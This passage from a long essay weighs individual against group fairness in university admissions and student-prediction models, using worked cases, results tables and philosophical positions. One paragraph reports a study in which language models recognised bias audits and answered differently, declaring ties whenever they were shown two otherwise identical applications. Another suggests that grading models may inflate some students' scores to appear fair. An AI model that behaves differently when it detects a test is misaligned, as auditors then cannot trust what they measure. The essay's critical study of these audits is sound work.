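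The best reply is that a metric is still useful for recording moral judgements and applying them consistently. If a university publishes its decision to treat 1250 and 1400 as equivalent, applicants can challenge the decision, and an auditor can check whether the university followed it. Fleisher considers this reply promising, although accepting it means giving up the claim that individual fairness defines fairness. That loss seems small for a university that only wants to make better decisions.

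Fleisher also doubts that a suitable metric always exists. In one example, Bridget and Claire both have a 3.8 grade average and a 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't choose between them. Claire then retakes the SAT and gets 1320, which improves her application, but the committee may reasonably still be unable to choose.

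Numerical distances can't represent this indecision if it means that Bridget and Claire are equally far from an ideal applicant. Bridget would have to be exactly as far away as both Claire with 1300 and Claire with 1320, but Claire with 1320 is closer to the ideal. Fleisher suggests replacing distances with a partial ranking, which can leave some pairs unordered but would place weaker limits on how differently a university could treat people. A committee could also reply that being unable to choose between two applicants doesn't commit it to any exact distance. It could use a rough metric with small distances between Bridget and both versions of Claire, which would at least prevent it from giving them very different chances of admission.

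### Warnings for students at George Mason University

Hu and Rangwala tested individual fairness on George Mason University records from 2009 to 2019. They used students' earlier grades to predict who would get below a 3.0 in a later course, with a separate model for each course. Their fairest model contains two neural networks, one for each sex, or one for black students and one for everyone else. Each student's grades go through both networks. Training penalizes the model for wrong predictions and for differences between the two networks' predictions for the same student.

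The table shows results for two of the five majors, averaged over courses, with sex as the attribute. The gap is the difference between the shares of men and women that a model flagged.

| Major and model | Accuracy | Gap | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science: ordinary model | 0.663 | 0.101 | 0.757 |
| Computer science: Joseph and colleagues' rule | 0.558 | 0.091 | 0.830 |
| Computer science: Hu and Rangwala's model | 0.618 | 0.004 | 0.956 |
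| Psychology: ordinary model | 0.777 | 0.019 | 0.958 |
| Psychology: Hu and Rangwala's model | 0.787 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

The ordinary model, a logistic regression, was not given students' sex, so it would have passed a test that changed only the label for sex. Yet it flagged men and women in computer science at rates 10 percentage points apart. Hu and Rangwala's model nearly closed that gap and gave similar students much more similar predictions, but its accuracy was 4.5 points lower.

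However, a model that gave every student the same prediction, as AdaFair did with the bar exam data, would do even better, with a gap of 0 and a consistency of 1. Its accuracy would equal the share of students in the larger category. If 61% of computer science students got at least a 3.0, predicting success for all of them would be right 61% of the time. A model that flagged a random 2% of students would have a consistency of about 0.96, the same as Hu and Rangwala's.

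Several of the results fit this explanation. In psychology, all five methods Hu and Rangwala compared had accuracies between 76% and 79% and consistencies of at least 0.94, as one would expect if most students did well and the models flagged hardly anyone. In computer science, with race as the attribute, Hu and Rangwala's own model had a consistency of 0.997 but an accuracy of only 59%. A model that flagged a substantial share of students would probably give neighbouring students different predictions more often than that.

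This isn't proof, because a model can also be consistent by separating strong and weak students cleanly. The share of students that each model flagged would probably show which happened, but Hu and Rangwala don't report it. Until someone does, I wouldn't treat these figures as evidence that a college can have useful warnings with almost no unfairness. If the model flagged almost nobody, both the men and the women who needed help would have gone without it.

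Hu and Rangwala say that their model also achieved group fairness because individual and group fairness are highly correlated. But near-constant predictions would produce the same correlation without being evidence about fairness. Still, Binns (2019) argues on philosophical grounds in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two don't fundamentally conflict.

The results by race are weaker still in some majors. Civil engineering had only 27 black students in ten years, so a test set of 15% of the records would include about four of them. The direction of the gap between men and women varied by course, which is a more useful finding. Men had lower grades overall, averaging 2.86 against 3.15 for women, but in some courses women were more likely to do badly. A college that corrected every course in the same direction would widen the gap in some of them.

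### Tracing the effects of sex and disability

Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, applied counterfactual fairness to records from US law schools, Britain's Open University and two Portuguese secondary schools. They compared three models, one that used the student's group, one that left it out, and one that left it out and also tried to remove its effects. For the Open University and the Portuguese schools, they used an algorithm to estimate from the data which facts about a student affected which others. The third model then used only the facts that, by this estimate, the student's group did not affect.

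In the Portuguese mathematics data, the average distance between the predictions for boys and girls was almost the same whether the model used students' sex (0.73 marks out of 20) or left it out (0.74). Removing the effects of sex cut the distance to 0.12, but raised the typical error in a student's predicted final mark from about 2 marks to more than 4. In the Open University data, predictions for students with and without a disability were barely closer when the model removed the effects of disability than when it left disability out.

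Kim and Kim conclude from the rise in error that performance in mathematics depends heavily on sex. I think their method explains the rise better. The algorithm estimated that sex affects study time, which affects first-period grades. The counterfactual model therefore couldn't use the grades from either earlier period, which are the obvious predictors of the final grade. Leaving out sex alone didn't increase the error of the simplest model, a linear regression.

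Removing those grades is also morally doubtful. Suppose girls at a school study more than boys, partly because of their upbringing, and get better grades as a result. Under counterfactual fairness, a prediction shouldn't use any of that advantage. A girl who had worked hard for two terms might reasonably object that her grades were her own achievement. To respect this, the school could decide that some effects of sex are acceptable, but it would then have to make another moral judgement about which ones.

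The tests also show less about individuals than the name suggests. Kim and Kim compared the overall spread of predictions between groups, so the result would be the same if two boys swapped predictions, leaving one boy's much too high and the other's much too low. The method protects individual students by design if the causal model is right, but closer group averages don't show that the model is right. The algorithm assumed that all effects were linear, and Kim and Kim discarded the weaker links.

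### The same work under different identities

For essays, individual fairness means that similar essays should get similar scores. Kim and Kim mention a 2022 proposal by Doewes and colleagues for evaluating this in automated scoring. Any such method has to measure the distance between two essays, which is difficult because an error that changes only a few words can ruin an argument. Researchers can avoid this problem by submitting one essay several times with different descriptions of its author. The distance between the copies is then zero under any metric that ignores the description, so their scores should differ only by chance.

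Early results suggested that they differed by more. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a study by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave the same writing different scores depending on the student's race, social class and type of school. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that changing "White" to "Black" in the instructions lowered ChatGPT's score for a third-grader's essay. This is weak evidence because it was a single demonstration, and language models often give different answers to the same question.

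In a larger test, *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* (2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 to score writing by 652 teenagers out of 100. Adding demographic information raised scores by about 2.2 points on average, and adding a scoring rubric lowered them by about 3. With both, scores were close to the original ones. The study suggests that newer models may be inflating the scores of marginalised students to seem fair. But white students gained 1.7 points, about the same as Hispanic students, while black and Asian students had no significant change. The extra points may have come more from including information about the writer than from race. About 79% of the sample were lesbian, gay, bisexual or queer, so the results may not apply to an ordinary class.

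*Dollar General or Whole Foods?* (2026) tested mathematics homework, which should leave less room for opinion. It compared two versions with the same sums and the same mistakes, one mentioning organic quinoa from Whole Foods, an expensive supermarket, and the other rice from Dollar General, a discount store. Eight language models graded each version 30 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the Whole Foods version about 10 percentage points more, and GPT-4 Turbo gave it about 2 points more. The small difference for GPT-4o mini could easily have been chance.

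The other five models gave both versions full marks, even though only four of the six answers were correct. Their lack of a gap therefore doesn't show how they would treat the two students if they noticed the mistakes. All the models also graded the same pair of homework papers, so even the 10-point gap might be different for other work.

Students can also be treated unequally in the comments they receive. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, had four language models write feedback on 600 essays by eighth-graders, varying only a sentence about the student. They looked for words significantly more common under one description than another. Feedback for students described by race, language background or disability often contained more praise and less substantial criticism. Education Week (2026) reports that the models more often told students of colour to "polish" their writing,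 and that comments for Latino students tended to assume limited English.

A student who gets praise instead of criticism may be happy with it and learn less. But the effects of race and sex were less stable than those of achievement or motivation. When Tan and colleagues compared results from two essay topics, only 24–38% of the most distinctive words for identity labels were the same, compared with 63–72% for the other labels. Using names such as Lakisha or Emily instead of explicit descriptions produced smaller and less consistent effects.

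Feedback may not need to be identical however a student is described. A good teacher might explain grammar differently to a student who is still learning English, and most people would consider that helpful. Race gives no comparable reason to do so. Tan and colleagues' test can show that the comments changed, but a school still has to decide which descriptions a grader should ignore.

Language models that advise students show mixed patterns of bias. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found that, when models had little other information, they rated low-income students lower for graduation planning than a student with no description. For college counselling, they rated Asian students and African American women higher. A single correction for "bias against minorities" would therefore miss some errors and worsen others. *Benchmarking Educational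 LLMs with Analytics* found that models differed in how they responded to explicit statements of a student's sex.

An essay can reveal its writer's sex or first language even when the description of the writer is left out. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o guessed writers' sex and whether English was their first language from their essays alone. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 86–96% of the time about sex and 75–87% about language. For some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. The model may have marked them down because it had inferred this, or the features of their writing that revealed it may have affected the score directly.

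Testing a whole application takes more work, because names and pronouns appear in essays, résumés and letters of recommendation. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes using a language model to replace each of these with a placeholder, then filling in male, female and neutral versions. To confirm that nothing else has changed, a program checks that putting the original details back reproduces the original document exactly.

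Even a careful swap may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant demographic difference after correction for multiple testing. But the models could nearly always recognise an obvious audit, and when they compared two otherwise identical applications, they declared a tie every time, whether the applicants differed in race or in a hobby. A college that finds no bias in such a test may therefore have learned only how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

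Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models favoured whichever candidate came first in a list, and that this effect was as large as any demographic effect they measured. If a college lists its applicants in random order, the bias harms no group on average, so a group audit won't find it. But it still gives two equally good applicants different chances for no reason. The college can test for it by submitting the same pair in both orders.

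## What it costs to satisfy both at once

A college that stops its model from favouring whoever comes first in a list makes individual decisions fairer without disadvantaging any group. In Case B, however, the majority scores higher on average and the university has only 100 places, so any extra place for one group means one fewer for the other. Comparing the single cutoff of 0.71 with Cole's equal-opportunity cutoffs, −0.02 for minority applicants and 0.81 for majority applicants, shows the trade-off between the two kinds of fairness.

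### Counting the unequal treatment

Switching from the single cutoff to Cole's cutoffs takes places from 12 majority applicants with scores between 0.71 and 0.81 and gives them to 12 minority applicants with scores between −0.02 and 0.71. About eight of the 12 who lose a place would have passed the first year, compared with about seven of the 12 who gain one. The expected number of passes among the 100 admitted students therefore falls only from about 76 to 75.

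The unequal treatment reaches many more people. About 120 majority applicants score between −0.02 and 0.81. The university refuses all of them but admits all 13 or so minority applicants in the same range. If each refused applicant in this range is paired with each admitted one, the refused applicant has the higher score in about 870 pairs. Under the single cutoff there are no such pairs.

Cole's rule treats 120 people worse than others with the same score, but 108 of them scored below 0.71 and would have missed out under the single cutoff too. The other 12 lose a place because of the rule. A critic who cites the 120 and a defender who cites the 12 are both describing it accurately. The gap in chances of passing is largest at the margin, where the last minority applicant to get in has about a 50% chance and the first majority applicant to miss out has a 68% chance.

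The single cutoff produces the opposite complaint, since minority applicants who would pass have only a 10% chance of a place, while majority applicants who would pass have a 37% chance. Of the 31 minority applicants who would pass, the university admits about 3 under the single cutoff and 10 under Cole's rule. Of the 200 majority applicants who would pass, it admits 73 under the single cutoff and 65 under Cole's rule.

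A majority applicant refused with a 0.80 can point to someone admitted with a 0.10. The single cutoff wrongly refuses about 28 minority applicants, but nobody knows which ones they are, so it is harder for any one of them to complain.

These complaints illustrate Robert Thorndike's 1971 remark that the individual and group definitions "will always be in conflict". Hutchinson and Mitchell also quote Sawyer and colleagues, who say that equal treatment for equal predictions doesn't produce equal selection for equal success, or vice versa.

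Even in Case B, the university could treat equal scores alike and still select both groups at the same rate. It could admit everyone who scores between −0.79 and −0.21, a band that contains 20% of each group and fills the 100 places. But it would then turn away all the best applicants, and only about 39% of the students it admitted would pass.

Nobody would adopt this rule, but it shows that the conflict arises only if we also require that a higher score never hurt an applicant. *Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) lists this requirement alongside individual and group fairness, and concludes that when groups have different spreads of scores, the only way to meet all three is to give everyone the same score. In Case B, that means a lottery in which every applicant has a 20% chance of admission, and about 46 of the 100 admitted students would pass instead of 76.

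### How far apart the groups are

Individual fairness doesn't always leave a gap between groups, and Dwork and colleagues prove how large a gap it can leave. Scale the two groups to the same size and pair each minority applicant with a majority applicant. An individually fair rule can't give the two members of a pair chances that differ by more than the distance between them. Averaging over all the pairs gives

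gap in selection rates ≤ average distance between the members of a pair.

This limit holds for any pairing, so the tightest limit is the smallest average distance, known as the Earthmover or Wasserstein distance between the groups. Dwork and colleagues also prove that, as long as no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair rule produces a gap of exactly this size. Individual fairness therefore guarantees nearly equal selection rates only if the groups are close together under the metric.

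In Case B, the two groups' score distributions are one standard deviation apart. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) explains that, for a single score, the distance is the average gap between people of the same rank in each group. At every rank, the minority applicant scores one point below the majority applicant, so the distance is 1. A limit of 1 permits a gap of 100 percentage points, the largest gap possible.

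The metric in the last section caps distance at 1, which allows a better pairing. About 62 of the 100 minority applicants can be paired with someone who has exactly their score, and most of the other 38 with someone a full point away or close to it. The average distance is then 0.37, so an individually fair rule could still leave a gap of 37 percentage points. If the groups' average scores differed by only 0.1, the largest possible gap would be about 4 percentage points.

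The lottery from the last section meets Dwork and colleagues' condition for every pair of applicants. It admits 4.7% of the minority and 23.9% of the majority, almost exactly the same rates as the single cutoff.

When groups are far apart, individual fairness may not prevent deliberate discrimination. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a lender shows one advertisement to people with good credit and another to people with poor credit. A minority makes up a tenth of the population, and 90% of its members have poor credit, compared with 10% of everyone else. If the lender replaces the second advertisement with a hostile message, it can drive away most of the minority and keep most of its other customers, while still treating people with similar credit alike.

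Experiments suggest that the distance between groups also matters when a method starts from group fairness. Using simulated data, Zhou (2022) found in *Group vs. individual algorithmic fairness* that achieving group fairness reduced individual fairness when the groups were far apart. This was more likely when the groups had different averages than when one was only more spread out. The reason is probably that correcting a difference in averages changes everybody's score, while correcting a difference in spread changes scores near the middle very little.

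### Methods that trade one against the other

Researchers have developed many methods for pursuing both kinds of fairness. Most keep similar treatment within each group by giving up some of it between groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes this compromise as workable even when the groups are very different. Benítez-Peña and colleagues review 16 works and sort the methods by whether they act before, during or after a model's training.

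Before training, a college can change the records that the model learns from. A common method, reweighing, makes some students count for more than others. A student who passed gets a weight of

(students in the group × students who passed) ÷ (all students × students in the group who passed),

and a student who failed gets the same formula with "failed" in place of "passed". If a college's records looked like Case B, each minority student who passed would count as about 1.49 students and each majority student who passed as 0.92. Both groups would then have a weighted pass rate of 46%, so the model would have less reason to associate group with success. But the weights depend only on a student's group and result, and nothing in the formula makes the model treat similar students alike. Other methods alter the records themselves while trying to keep students who were close together close.

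During training, the college can penalise the model for both kinds of unfairness. The model then minimises

prediction error + λ₁ × (gap between groups) + λ₂ × (differences between similar students),

where the college chooses λ₁ and λ₂. Suppose one model has an error of 0.20, a gap of 0.10 and differences of 0.05, and another has 0.22, 0.02 and 0.08. If λ₁ is 0.1 and λ₂ is 1, the totals are 0.26 and 0.30, so the first model wins. If the college swaps the two weights, the totals are about 0.31 and 0.25, and the second wins. About 60% of the works in the review act during training, but Benítez-Peña and colleagues found little guidance on how to choose the weights.

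The college can adjust a trained model's scores without changing the model. Zehlike and colleagues first find a compromise distribution between the groups, chosen to minimize the total of squared changes to people's scores. They then move each person's score an adjustable fraction θ, from 0 to 1, of the way to the score at the same rank in the compromise distribution. The college then applies one cutoff to the adjusted scores.

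In Case B the compromise distribution has an average of −0.2, because the majority is four times as large as the minority. Minority applicants' scores therefore rise by 0.8 × θ and majority applicants' scores fall by 0.2 × θ. These changes have the same effect as leaving the scores alone and using two cutoffs that are θ apart. The single cutoff corresponds to a θ of 0, Thorndike's rule to 0.67, Cole's to 0.83 and equal selection rates to 1.

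| θ | Cutoffs (minority / majority) | Majority applicants refused at scores that admit minority applicants | Chance of a place for applicants who would pass (minority / majority) | Admitted students who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0 | 10% / 37% | 76 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 / 0.76 | 70 | 22% / 35% | 76 |
| 0.83 | −0.02 / 0.81 | 120 | 32% / 32% | 75 |
| 1 | −0.16 / 0.84 | 145 | 38% / 31% | 74 |

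At the halfway setting, minority applicants' chance of admission has more than doubled with almost no reduction in passes, but the university already refuses 70 majority applicants with scores that would get a minority applicant admitted. The method preserves the ranking within each group, so all the unequal treatment is between groups.

That unequal treatment can be extreme. Zehlike and colleagues imagine a college that admits the top half of its applicants, who come from two groups of equal size. Scores run from 0 to 0.5 in one group and from 0.5 to 1 in the other, so the best applicant in the lower group and the worst in the higher group both score about 0.5. With θ at 1, the adjusted scores in both groups run from 0.25 to 0.75. The applicant from the lower group then gets about 0.75 and is admitted, while the one from the higher group gets about 0.25 and is rejected.

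Adjusting θ may also have less effect in practice than in theory. Zehlike and colleagues tested it on simulated scores for 100,000 people in six groups of about the same size. Setting θ to 1 should give each group its proportional share of the people selected, however many are taken from the top of the ranking. But the worst-off group reached 80% of its share only when the list included 91,000 people, hardly better than the 95,000 it took with θ at 0. They warn that the method struggles with groups that are small or have little variation in their scores. This group wasn't small, so a college should check the adjusted ranking instead of relying on the value of θ.

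Another method repairs a side effect of equalising error rates. To achieve equalised odds, a lender may need two cutoffs for each group and a lottery for applicants between them. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) shows how crude this can be. In its data, white borrowers with credit scores of 25 and 49.5 had the same 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. A borrower with 24.5 had no chance, though only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25.

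Small and colleagues replace the flat lottery with chances that rise smoothly with the score. On data about loans and reoffending, this barely changed accuracy or equalized odds. It helps people just below a cutoff, but Small and colleagues assume that two people from different groups are never similar, so it would not help the 120 majority applicants in Case B, who are comparing themselves with people in the other group.

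Few of these methods have been tested on student data. The most common datasets in the review cover income, reoffending and credit, and only four of the 16 works used educational records. One of the four, *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (Xu and Strohmer, 2024), includes data on law students. It calculates a limit on how far apart two students' predictions could end up after an adjustment for group fairness. For two students with identical records, the largest of three adjustments gave a limit three times as high as the smallest did. These limits describe the worst case, and real differences could be smaller.

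### What happened with Texas test results

In *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models*, Stinar and Bosch (2022) used results from STAAR, the Texas state tests, for more than 5 million students between 2012 and 2019 to train three kinds of model to predict who would pass. They applied four correction methods to each kind and measured fairness in four ways. On average, the corrections improved fairness by 22%.

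The table shows two of the methods. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random student who passed above a random student who failed, so guessing scores 0.5. The gap is the average difference between groups in how often the model predicts a pass, calculated separately for students who passed and students who failed.

| Model | Correction | AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 0.58 | 0.12 |
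| Logistic regression | Reweighing | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Logistic regression | Equalized odds | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Random forest | None | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Random forest | Reweighing | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Random forest | Equalized odds | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Extremely randomised trees | None | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Extremely randomised trees | Reweighing | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Extremely randomised trees | Equalized odds | 0.44 | 0.61 |

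The average of 22% includes some bad results. The equalized odds method is meant to close this gap, but it widened it in two models and left it unchanged in the third. Reweighing greatly narrowed the gap in two models, but their predictions were then barely better than guessing. Seven of the 12 corrected models did no better than chance. The original models were also poor predictors, so there was little accuracy to lose.

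Stinar and Bosch were more concerned about what the methods did to individual students. One method edits the data to hide which group each student belongs to, and it changed some students recorded as female to Asian. The two methods based on equalized odds changed whether students counted as passing or failing. If a school used the corrected output to decide whom to support, a student who had failed might get no help because the method had relabelled them as having passed to balance the groups. Another student might get help they didn't need. Both would have a good complaint under individual fairness, but it wouldn't show up in the group figures.

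Some of the strangest results may come from the data, which had at most one demographic label per student. A student recorded as female had no recorded race, and a student recorded as Asian had no recorded sex. Comparing such groups makes little sense, and a college with complete records might get better results. It should still check which students' predictions a correction changes, not only whether the fairness measure improves.

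### When both improve together

The two kinds of fairness can improve together when the same error harms both. In Case A, the minority would pass as often as the majority, but the test scores them a full point too low. If the university ignored this and applied a cutoff of 0.71 to everyone, it would admit about 4% of the minority and 24% of the majority. It would also refuse about 20 minority applicants whose chances of passing were at least as good as those of some majority applicants it admitted. Adding the missing point to minority applicants' scores equalises the selection rates and admits about 16 of those 20. The other four or so are still refused, but everyone admitted has a better chance of passing than they do.

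This fits *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), which says the trade-off generally arises when the groups' true scores are distributed differently. In Case A, the true scores have the same distribution and only the test makes the groups look different.

Cases A and B have the same test scores, and only the students' later results distinguish them. A method that adjusts scores without using those results, such as the dial, makes the same changes in both cases. With θ at 1, the dial corrects an error in Case A but gives 145 majority applicants grounds for complaint in Case B.

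Removing arbitrary differences can also help individuals without making groups less equal. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) tested methods for group fairness on data that included a survey of US high-school students and a Brazilian school exam. Models that scored well on accuracy and group fairness could still disagree about the same student, like the two admissions models described earlier. Averaging the predictions of several models reduced the disagreement. The drawback, according to Benítez-Peña and colleagues, is having to train the model repeatedly.

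Benítez-Peña and colleagues report that adjusting the two penalties during training often reveals settings that improve both group and individual fairness. Once the college has reached the best available combinations, it can improve one kind of fairness only by giving up some of the other or some accuracy. A joint improvement can also mean little if the model has started predicting nearly the same thing for everyone, as may have happened in Hu and Rangwala's study.

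A better test is the most dependable way to reduce the conflict. Suppose the university in Case B found a test that predicted first-year results perfectly. Under a single cutoff, minority applicants who would pass would then have a 34% chance of a place, and majority applicants who would pass would have a 45% chance. With the existing test, those chances are 10% and 37%. Cole's cutoffs would be 0.61 and 0.78, and the number of majority applicants refused at scores that admit minority applicants would fall from 120 to about 22. Some conflict would remain because about 231 applicants would pass and there are only 100 places. The single cutoff gives those places to the applicants who would get the best results, while Cole's rule shares them equally among everyone who would pass.

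## The arguments over which notion should govern

Two people can agree on every number in Case B and still disagree about who should get in.

### Three positions from 1976

In 1976, the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt sorted views on fair selection into three ethical positions. An unqualified individualist wants the university to admit the applicants with the best predicted results, using any information that improves the predictions, including race and sex. A qualified individualist wants the same but won't let the university use race or sex in the predictions. A supporter of quotas wants each group to get a set share of the places, filled by the best applicants in that group.

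The two cases from Cole show how much these positions can differ. The test underrates minority applicants in Case A but not in Case B. The table gives the share of applicants the university would admit from each group, with the minority group first.

| Position | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified individualism | 20% / 20% | 4.5% / 23.9% |
| Qualified individualism | 4.5% / 23.9% | 4.5% / 23.9% |
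| Quota by share of applicants | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |

Only the unqualified individualist treats the cases differently. In Case A, a qualified individualist has to leave a known error in the scores, because correcting it means using group membership.

Unqualified individualism can also work against a minority. An unqualified individualist who trusted the studies in which the SAT overpredicted black students' college grades would lower the grades predicted for black applicants because of their race. Few people would defend that in public, so most people who want a university to "just take the best students" are probably qualified individualists.

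The National Merit Scholarship competition in the United States already uses quotas. It gives each state a number of semifinalists in proportion to its share of the country's graduating high-school seniors, and the state's highest scorers fill the places. In 2013, the campaign group FairTest listed cutoffs of 203 for West Virginia and 222 for Virginia, so a student who scored 215 would have qualified in West Virginia but not in Virginia. Someone who accepts state quotas but rejects racial quotas needs an argument specifically about race, because an argument against quotas in general would rule out both.

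Hunter and Schmidt criticised each of the statistical definitions they reviewed. They concluded that nobody could define the fair use of a test without investigating what causes the differences between groups. Hutchinson and Mitchell think computer scientists could learn from this period by connecting their own criteria explicitly to social values.

### The case for putting individuals first

Aristotle thought the best flutes should go to the best players, regardless of family. If a university place likewise exists for a purpose, such as training engineers, there is a good case for giving it to whoever would serve that purpose best. An applicant's group is then irrelevant, except perhaps as evidence of how well the applicant would do.

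In a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*, Sharad Goel, who has studied AI-written admissions essays, argued that it is often better to treat people with similar risks similarly than to equalise error rates. He argued that equalising error rates can harm the groups it is supposed to protect.

That harm could come about in Case B, where equal opportunity admits 12 extra minority students, of whom between six and seven would pass. If failing harms a student more than about 1.3 times as much as passing helps, perhaps because of debt, these 12 students are worse off on average than if the university had refused them; otherwise they are better off. Applicants can turn down a place, so a university could reduce the harm by telling them honestly how likely they are to pass.

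The individualist's case also depends on whether scores measure what makes someone deserve a place. Sturm and Guinier describe a "stock story" in which an assessment is fair if everyone takes the same test and the assessor evaluates every result the same way. They complain that many critics of affirmative action treat a ranking on paper-and-pencil tests as merit itself. In Case B, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen majority applicants would get the better first-year result only two times out of three. That is a strong reason to look for a better test, but not by itself a reason to favour a group. Until the university has better information, ranking by score gives it the best expected results.

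### Can a group suffer an injustice that its members don't?

In *On the Parity of Groups*, Havender gives individualism a deeper foundation by arguing that justice to a group is nothing more than justice to its members. If the university has treated every applicant fairly, then it has treated every group fairly, whatever the admission rates. If it has treated a group unfairly, it must have wronged particular people, and it should stop, compensate them and punish those responsible.

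Havender objects that a preference for a whole group does none of this. Under equal opportunity in Case B, the 12 majority applicants who lose their places are the weakest of those who would have got in, and nobody claims that they wronged anyone. The 12 minority applicants who replace them needn't be victims either. Havender notes that a university could at least spread the burden by adding places instead of reassigning them. If it admitted 112 students on the same budget, each would get about 11% less teaching. Nobody would lose a place, but about 108 majority applicants would still be rejected with scores high enough for minority applicants to get in.

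Havender's remedy works well when it is clear who did the wrong and who was harmed. If an examiner marked 40 scripts too harshly, the exam board can find those 40 students and correct their marks. Unequal schooling is rarely so easy to trace. Hundreds of officials may have underfunded a district's schools over several decades, and nobody can say which pupils would have scored higher with better teachers. If a remedy requires identifying both the victims and the people responsible, most of these pupils will never receive it.

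The other problem is that comparing individuals may not reveal a disadvantage. Havender gives an example that helps his opponents. Suppose one stage of selection changes the ratio of two groups from 50:50 to 55:45. Ten such stages would change it to about 88:12. Havender argues that people might be alarmed by the final ratio yet find no single stage responsible for it.

Each stage could still be slightly unfair. Suppose 100 students from each group reach one stage, and 55 from the first group and 45 from the second pass it. The 95% confidence interval for that 10-point gap runs from about −4 to 24 points, so an auditor couldn't rule out chance. A student comparing two files would have even less evidence. Only the figures for the whole sequence would show that something was wrong. Havender could reply that any injustice still consists of wrongs to individuals, and that seems right for this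 example. But then an individualist also needs group figures, as evidence of wrongs that individuals can't detect themselves.

Havender also doubts that group figures are good evidence. In autumn 1973, Berkeley's graduate school accepted about 20% fewer women than one would expect if men and women had equal chances of admission. Yet few of its 101 departments had a significant imbalance, and those that favoured women outweighed those that favoured men. A larger share of the women than of the men had applied to departments that were hard to get into.

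For example, suppose one department admits 20% of both its male and female applicants, and another admits 60% of both. If 800 women and 200 men apply to the first, and 200 women and 800 men apply to the second, the university admits 28% of the women and 52% of the men. Havender concedes that earlier discrimination, such as biased advice to undergraduates, might explain why women chose the harder departments. The Berkeley figures are therefore a reason not to blame the admissions committee for the overall gap, but they don't show that women had been treated fairly before they applied.

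Equal group figures can also hide bias. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model can favour a group on one fact and penalise it on another, so that the biases cancel out. For example, a model might give girls too little credit for science competitions and too much for volunteering. Girls and boys could then have the same admission rate, even though girls who excel at science lose places they deserve.

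Ferrara proposes measuring how much each fact about a person raised or lowered a model's prediction for them. A second model then predicts people's groups from these contributions alone. If it does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently.

But this test depends on a controversial idea of equal treatment. The single cutoff in Case B uses only the test score. If the second model saw the scores of one majority and one minority applicant and guessed that the higher scorer belonged to the majority, it would be right 76% of the time. The single cutoff would therefore fail this test, even though it treats everyone with the same score alike. Havender would presumably call it an ideal example of equal treatment.

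### When the gap comes from unequal schooling

Anyone who gives priority to group fairness has to explain what is wrong with a gap between groups. *Relative notions of fairness* notes that there are many reasons to object to such a gap. In education, the most persuasive is often that the gap comes from something students didn't choose.

Binns connects this reason to luck egalitarianism, which holds that inequalities are just only if they don't result from brute luck. A child doesn't choose to attend a school with no physics teacher. If such schools explain the one-point gap in Case B, a university that uses the single cutoff refuses some applicants at 18 because of bad luck they had at 12. The accuracy of the prediction doesn't justify this, since the prediction is accurate partly because the bad luck has lasting effects. Racism or sexism at the university can also lower some students' results,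 in which case the university would be refusing applicants because of its own failings.

However, it is hard to say what counts as luck. Some egalitarians think that people should be free to benefit from their natural talents, while others regard talent as luck too. Critics of the theory add that people shouldn't suffer for some of their free choices. A student who spent evenings looking after a sick grandmother chose to study less, but few people would want an admissions office to hold that against the student.

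Even if everyone agreed about luck, a group's average is weak evidence about any one member. Suppose 60 of the 100 minority applicants in Case B went to poor schools, and so did 60 of the 400 majority applicants. An allowance for the minority would reach only 60 of the 120 applicants from poor schools, and it would also go to 40 applicants from good schools.

Equal opportunity may even do the most for the minority applicants who need it least. Suppose minority applicants from poor schools score 0.75 points lower on average than other minority applicants, while the group's overall average and spread stay the same. Of the roughly 16 admitted under equal opportunity, about 11 would come from the 40 who went to good schools, and only about five from the 60 who went to poor ones.

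One way round this is to put a value on each outcome, as Petersen and Novick proposed in 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote them as saying that the real problem was "to find some rational basis for providing compensatory treatment for the disadvantaged".

For instance, a university could count a pass by a student from a poor school as worth 1.4 and any other pass as worth 1. It would then prefer an applicant from a poor school with a 50% chance of passing (0.5 × 1.4 = 0.70) to an applicant from a good school with a 68% chance (0.68). These are roughly the chances at the margin under equal opportunity, but here the allowance depends on the applicant's school instead of race, so it would reach all 120 applicants from poor schools and nobody else.

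Disadvantage is hard to measure. A university can look up a school's results or ask about family income, but it can't easily find out whether teachers expected less of a student because of race. The 40 minority applicants from good schools may have faced such low expectations too, and an allowance based only on schools would miss this. This is a reason to include race among the measures of disadvantage, but not to make it the only one. A majority applicant from a good school may still object to losing a place to someone with a lower score, but the university can at least point to a disadvantage the other applicant faced.

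### Binns's case that the principles agree

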